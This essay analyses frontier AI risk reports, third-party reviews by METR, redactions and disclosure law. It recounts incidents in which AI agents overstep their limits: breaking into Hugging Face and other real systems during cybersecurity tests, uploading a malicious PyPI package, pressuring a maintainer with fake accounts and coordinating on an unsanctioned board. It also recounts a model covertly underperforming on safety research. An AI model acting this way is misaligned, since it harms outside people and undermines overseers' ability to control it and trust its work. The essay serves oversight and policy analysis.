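METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, assessed companies instead of individual models. This makes sense for this threat because the same model has very different opportunities in different companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI.

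METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones. By its account, the danger was small because the agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against efforts to find them and shut them down. METR expected their ability to do so to grow substantially within months.

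When Anthropic raised its own rating to "low" in August, it still thought its arguments probably supported "very low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall rating couldn't have been "very low" anyway, because the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is rated low in Claim 8, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR found that about 1,200 agents were communicating on an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the first large waves of activity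 on the internet to June. They campaign against building superhuman AI and treat the episode as support for their case.

The agents broke into an outside company for a goal as narrow as a test score. This is hard to reconcile with the view that misalignment is dangerous only when a model has ambitions of its own. It also weakens the premise that known misalignment does little harm, because the main reason to believe that premise was that the models were only trying to do well at their tasks.

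Agents that share a message board can learn from each other's failures, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. This complicates the argument that a model would be caught because it would have to try many times. Anthropic's estimate depends on repeated attempts favouring the defender, but with hundreds of cooperating agents they may favour the attacker.

The episode weakens Claim 1 less. The agents left enough of a record for METR to reconstruct much of their reasoning and collaboration afterwards, which wouldn't have been possible if they had been good at hiding. A company other than Anthropic had trained and supervised them. Even so, Anthropic says in the August report that the incident made it less confident in one of its reasons for thinking pervasive misalignment unlikely, which was based on experiments with deliberately misaligned models.

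### Anthropic's own incidents

Four of Anthropic's models also broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents occurred in seven runs, each with one model working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, decided it was in a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it realised its error. When Anthropic reran the episode from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems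 after failing to find a way to abandon the task.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model wrote more often that harm was possible, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

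Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, based on the models' statements that they thought the targets were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now describes the behaviour as misaligned in two ways: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

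The change of description matters to the risk assessment because Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. The incidents hardly counted under the first description but count fully under the second. Even in people, though, it is hard to tell an honest mistake from a convenient one. To investigate, Anthropic had to rerun the episodes with altered evidence and examine the model's internal states, which provided only weak evidence.

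The incidents weaken three of the premises. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, so a clean alignment assessment is less reassuring than it appears in the August report. Claim 1 depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, which turned out to be a less reliable guide to the model's motives than expected. Most directly, Claim 2 concerns how severe the consequences of known kinds of misalignment can be, and Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of this.

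Other premises held up, as the models pursued no goals beyond the exercise, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to conceal their actions, and some tried to stop. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it's unclear what they would do in a real one.

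A separate case is harder to explain as confusion about a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall.

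### Worse work on safety research

None of these incidents involved much concealment from the developer, but a case OpenAI reported in November 2026 did. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when it was presented as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

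This closely resembles the first of Anthropic's eight pathways, in which a model holds back effort across many safety tasks. It weakens Claim 1 more than the break-ins do, because the model kept quiet about what it was doing. It also weakens the expectation that people would notice sandbagging. A poor result on one task looks like an ordinary failure, and someone has to compare many results on tasks that differ only in their stated purpose to see the pattern.

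The gap also appeared between one model and a later one, as one would expect from Anthropic's warning about sudden changes with scale. Finding no problems in earlier models is therefore a weaker reason for confidence in the next one.

The finding is far from a catastrophe. The shortfall was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which doesn't suggest a plan to help future models escape control. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz had judged that some sandbagging from lack of motivation clearly existed, but probably not enough to be a serious problem on its own. Still, a drop of more than a third in completed items is a sizeable loss if a company plans to have models do most of its safety research. OpenAI did not find the exact cause,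 so it can't be confident that the next model won't have the problem.

### What still keeps the risk low

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe as low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes METR as agreeing with the conclusion but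 questioning the method.

Anthropic also cites its models' limited capability, but it argues mainly that dangerous tendencies are unlikely and that it would catch them. If METR is right, those two claims aren't yet strong enough to support the conclusion without the claim about capability. The risk rating would then have to rise as models became more capable, even if their tendencies stayed the same.

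Limits on capability are getting harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it prioritised poorly in open-ended work. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

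Measuring tendencies is no easier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for finding out whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that models may have learned in training to do well on the existing alignment tests. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly produce much more capable systems. An assessment that depends on what models can't yet do may therefore be out of date by the time the next assessment appears.

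## How much of the reasoning the public can see

Outsiders can dispute only the parts of a risk argument that a developer publishes. Mowshowitz could challenge Anthropic's high estimate for novel weapons, 1 in 50 per decade, because Anthropic had published the ranges behind it. Nobody can do the same for OpenAI's thresholds, because OpenAI gives no figure for the "meaningful" increase in risk they are supposed to mark.

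### Four degrees of openness

A developer can publish its capability threshold, its test results, how it expects the capability to lead to harm, and the estimates and assumptions behind its judgment that this is likely enough to matter. Each lets readers check something they would otherwise have to take on trust.

| What the developer publishes | What readers can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
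| Threshold | Check whether the developer acted when it said it would | OpenAI's High level for biological weapons |
| Test results | Compare models and spot weak tests | o3's scores on four biology tests |
| Pathway | Look for a missing or unlikely step | Anthropic's eight pathways for misaligned AI |
| Estimates and assumptions | Change a number and see whether the conclusion survives | Anthropic's ranges for novel weapons |

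OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all publish thresholds. OpenAI also publishes detailed test results, but readers see its threat models mostly through the wording of its thresholds. Google DeepMind publishes its critical capability levels and explains that it derives them from pathways. It has published test results too, though its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gives no human scores for comparison. Meta discloses more about pathways, naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and some scenarios that could lead to them, but it withholds the individual steps.

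Anthropic publishes the most reasoning, although unevenly. Its risk reports describe pathways for all four of its priority threats, but it has given numerical ranges only for novel weapons. In some cases, the company may not have settled on an estimate to publish. Its staff disagree, for example, about how probable a catastrophe from automated research is.

An outsider, Righetti, has published more than any of these companies on one narrow threat, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. He gave central estimates and ranges, along with the inputs he used, so anyone who thinks would-be attackers are ten times rarer than he assumed can redo the calculation.

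### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them under four headings. They accompanied each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can see the basis for each score.

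Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found at any of the twelve.

| Heading | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
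| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The last row covers most of the reasoning from capability to risk: how much risk a company will accept, how it turns that limit into thresholds, and why its safeguards would keep the risk below the limit. A company with poor governance could improve a great deal by copying its competitors, but copying would help much less with risk analysis. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve frameworks would still score only 28 percent there. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

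OpenAI scored 25 percent for third-party validation because it consults outsiders about its threat models but approves the final versions internally. An outside expert might have contributed to a threat model without knowing whether OpenAI followed the advice.

The scores need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues based the criteria on a risk management framework that three of them had helped write, so a company that manages risk well in some other way would still lose marks. They scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does, and focused more on whether a commitment existed than on how good it was. They also suggest a more charitable explanation for why even the highest risk analysis scores were low: companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

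The study also predates Anthropic's first risk report under its new policy. Anthropic now puts much of its analysis in those reports, so a score based only on its framework would leave that analysis out. But a higher score for one company out of twelve would barely change the median.

### Standards for reporting tests

Framework scores don't show how well companies explain particular test results. In the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts graded seven companies. Only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological terrorism. One expert commented that even these three usually left out an explicit argument linking a test to the risk. Stein-Perlman similarly complained that companies rarely explained why high scores implied safety.

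McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard called STREAM in August 2025 to fix this for chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template. In it, a developer can report what a test measures, which threat it bears on, how the evaluators ran it, how well people do on it, and how the result affected the developer's decision. The developer should also say what result would have changed its conclusion.

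That last item would be the most useful, because a developer that names the result in advance can't easily explain it away later. Publishing it would also reveal almost nothing sensitive. An attacker would learn nothing about viruses from a statement such as "We would have applied stricter safeguards if the model had beaten the experts' consensus." But STREAM is a standard for reporting tests, so a company could fill in every line of the template without estimating how likely an attack is, or how much a better score would raise that likelihood.

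### What secrecy protects

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, and the reasons cover some parts of the argument much better than others.

The clearest case for withholding information is when it would help attackers. Meta can reasonably keep private a list of the laboratory steps where beginners usually fail, with notes on which ones a model can help with, because a beginner could use it to cause harm. Test questions should also be protected, partly because published answers may end up in the training data of later models.

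An attacker seems much less likely to benefit from knowing a company's estimate of how many people attempt such attacks, or how much risk the company will accept. Righetti has published estimates of the number of attackers for bioterrorism, and Murray and colleagues have done the same for ransomware gangs. If those figures are safe to publish, a company's probably are too. An estimate of how often safeguards fail is a harder case, because it might encourage people to try to get past them. Publishing a wide range would reveal less while still letting readers check the calculation.

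Security is a good reason to withhold details of how a company protects its model weights and monitors its models. Thieves could use those details, and so might a misaligned model that had read about its own monitoring. But companies can describe a lot without revealing them. Anthropic's August report, for example, has an appendix on how the company monitors models internally and how it evaluated the monitors. Some details also become safe to disclose later. It would have been reckless to announce in March 2026 that contractors could use Claude without the biological weapons classifiers, but by August Anthropic had closed the gap and could disclose it.

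Commercial interest is the broadest reason for withholding information, since nearly any fact about training might help a competitor. It rarely stops readers from assessing arguments about weapons, which rely on facts that aren't trade secrets, such as the number of terrorists. But the evidence about automated AI research often is a trade secret. To judge whether AI is speeding up a company's progress, readers would want to know how much computing power the company uses, how quickly its algorithms improve and how its staff spend their time.

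Anthropic publishes some information that makes it look bad, which suggests that it isn't withholding information just to hide bad news. Mowshowitz discusses several awkward episodes from the August report, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and unrestricted agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

### Anthropic's redactions

Redactions are useful for testing these reasons, because readers can see where something is missing and an outside reviewer can compare the redacted and unredacted versions. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's reports. Early on, it judged the redactions by four criteria: their scope, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they were material to any disagreement METR had with the report.

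In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic cut technical details about how it filters training data and trains models, how one generation differs from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. It marked each cut. METR agreed with the reasons but found that two cuts mattered to its assessment. One concealed how much more "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4 than for earlier models. The other concealed some differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

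These details mattered because part of the case for safety was that the new models weren't dramatically more capable than familiar ones. Readers who don't know the size of the jump can follow that argument but can't judge its strength. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details, and recommended that it summarise them. Readers of the final report could at least learn that METR had received the estimate.

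Anthropic redacted five passages of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR had minor disagreements with the labels and thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions, so a careful member of the public could have assessed the report almost as well as METR did.

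One redaction in the February 2026 risk report is harder to assess because Anthropic removed an appendix's title as well as its text. The table of contents lists it as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Its position may hint at its subject, but a reader can't tell which of the report's claims, if any, depend on it.

### Missing text that nobody marked

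Readers can see where a company has redacted a report, but they can't tell when it has left evidence out entirely. While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its assessment. For example, METR had flagged a significant issue with what Anthropic disclosed about its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. METR wanted to know whether these environments rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic privately described the results of automated scans and a human review, and METR downgraded the issue to a minor one. Anthropic also told METR that the scanning had failed on 4 percent of the environments.

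Anthropic also answered METR privately about a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It said that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes elsewhere in the report. Someone who had only the report could not have made either adjustment. METR did not review whether the report should have included the material Anthropic shared privately.

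The public version can also be older than the one reviewers see. METR (2026) assessed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one.

A more serious difference appeared in August. Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times on one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

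The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess of 1.97, but it was misleading because Anthropic's own threshold is two and the true figure was possibly higher. Someone who reads "not yet" will probably imagine a comfortable margin, and so may not ask what the company plans to do in the near term. Anthropic may well have needed to hide the data behind the estimate, but that doesn't explain why it left out the uncertainty, since it is hard to see how disclosing that the figure was rough would have helped competitors.

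### Reviewers who see the full text

A company that can't publish its evidence can show it to a reviewer the public trusts. METR has become the main such reviewer of Anthropic's arguments about misaligned AI and automated research. METR's access and its findings about withheld material have varied widely.

| METR's review | What it could see | How much the withheld material mattered |
|---|---|---|
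| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, an internal critique, sample test data, interviews with staff | Two subjects were material, and METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold them |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Full report, a draft internal critique, answers to questions | Little influence on the conclusions |
| AI agents inside four companies, May 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | Not important, except where METR noted otherwise |
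| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | Withheld examples lowered METR's view of the monitoring |
| Pace of AI research, November 2026 | Staff interviews and internal data over eleven weeks | Most of the key evidence is missing from the public version |

A reviewer can improve a report as well as judge it. A draft of METR's review of the 2025 pilot listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final review listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the problems. METR also asked questions a reader might never think of, such as whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

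The October 2026 review is the best evidence that redactions can hide important information. After seeing examples in the internal report that Anthropic left out of the public one, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Careful readers of the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. Because of the review, they know to be less confident, but not by how much, and they can't check whether METR read the examples correctly.

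Anthropic had the right to veto that review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions. The veto right matters even when unused, because the public might never learn that a harsh review existed if Anthropic vetoed it. The published reviews could therefore be a favourable selection, though nothing suggests that this has happened.

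A newer arrangement deals with part of this problem. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the staff's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese-language article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

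Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and used that right heavily. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help its competitors move faster.

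If the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast, helping every other developer speed up is a harm in itself, so there is a case for withholding evidence that would help them. This is also the reason that best protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell how much was withheld to prevent harm and how much to protect that lead. METR partly made up for this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

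The public did get some of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers who prefer one of those methods can argue for a different answer, which they can't do with the redacted evidence. The redactions are a greater loss because, according to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders could more easily accept METR's word on a fact than on a judgement about which both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain.

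Redactions may matter more now because the reviewer had more access, even if Anthropic has not become more secretive. METR, which took no payment apart from free use of the models, had about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August to October. They held around fifteen interviews and looked at data on training compute, headcount and AI use. A reviewer with that much access will see much more confidential information than one who only reads a report, so it may be unable to publish a larger share of what it learns. Better access can therefore make the verdict more reliable but harder for anyone else to check.

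### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law guarantees the public a threshold and some account of the results, but it doesn't require developers to publish their full pathways to harm or the probabilities they assumed. A summary could therefore describe risk largely in words such as "low".

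Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries matter for automated research and misaligned AI because a model may do harm before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

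Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a statement that a company "may consider" pausing development is much harder to violate than a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 100,000.

The EU's code of practice asks companies to disclose much more of their reasoning, but mostly to officials. Companies that sign the safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model they put on the market. The report must include the results of their risk modelling, their assumptions about how people will use the model, and a justification for considering the risk acceptable. It must also describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.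 Stein-Perlman and Reed et al. both looked for this information in public reports and couldn't find it.

Companies publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This approach avoids most of the harms of disclosure and requires companies to write down reasoning they might otherwise have left vague. It works only if the AI Office has enough people who can tell a good risk model from a bad one. Independent biologists and security researchers, who might notice an error that officials miss, never see the full document.

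### Proposals for going further

Cotra, who works for METR, argues that audits and verification are premature because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence, and to publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator like METR wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

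Cotra gives three reasons for this. Competing companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing it privately is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry could help write safety standards, and they have less to gain from rapid progress than employees do. And if evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, it is easier to see which are competent and harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

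The last point applies to METR itself, whose verdict on the risk from misaligned AI is more reassuring than its opinion of Anthropic's arguments for that verdict. Readers can only judge whether METR is too trusting or too critical by seeing the evidence it saw. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency isn't possible. For example, METR described its methods in its report on the Hugging Face break-in but didn't publish its prompts or code. She wrote this in September, about six weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research with most of the best evidence removed.

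Developers could make other improvements before the dispute over trade secrets ends. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies state how much risk they will tolerate, as a probability and a severity, so that outsiders would notice if they later relaxed the limit. This would not reveal training methods or weaknesses in safeguards, but all twelve companies scored below 25 percent for stating their risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to log and justify changes to their frameworks. Anthropic already publishes a log.
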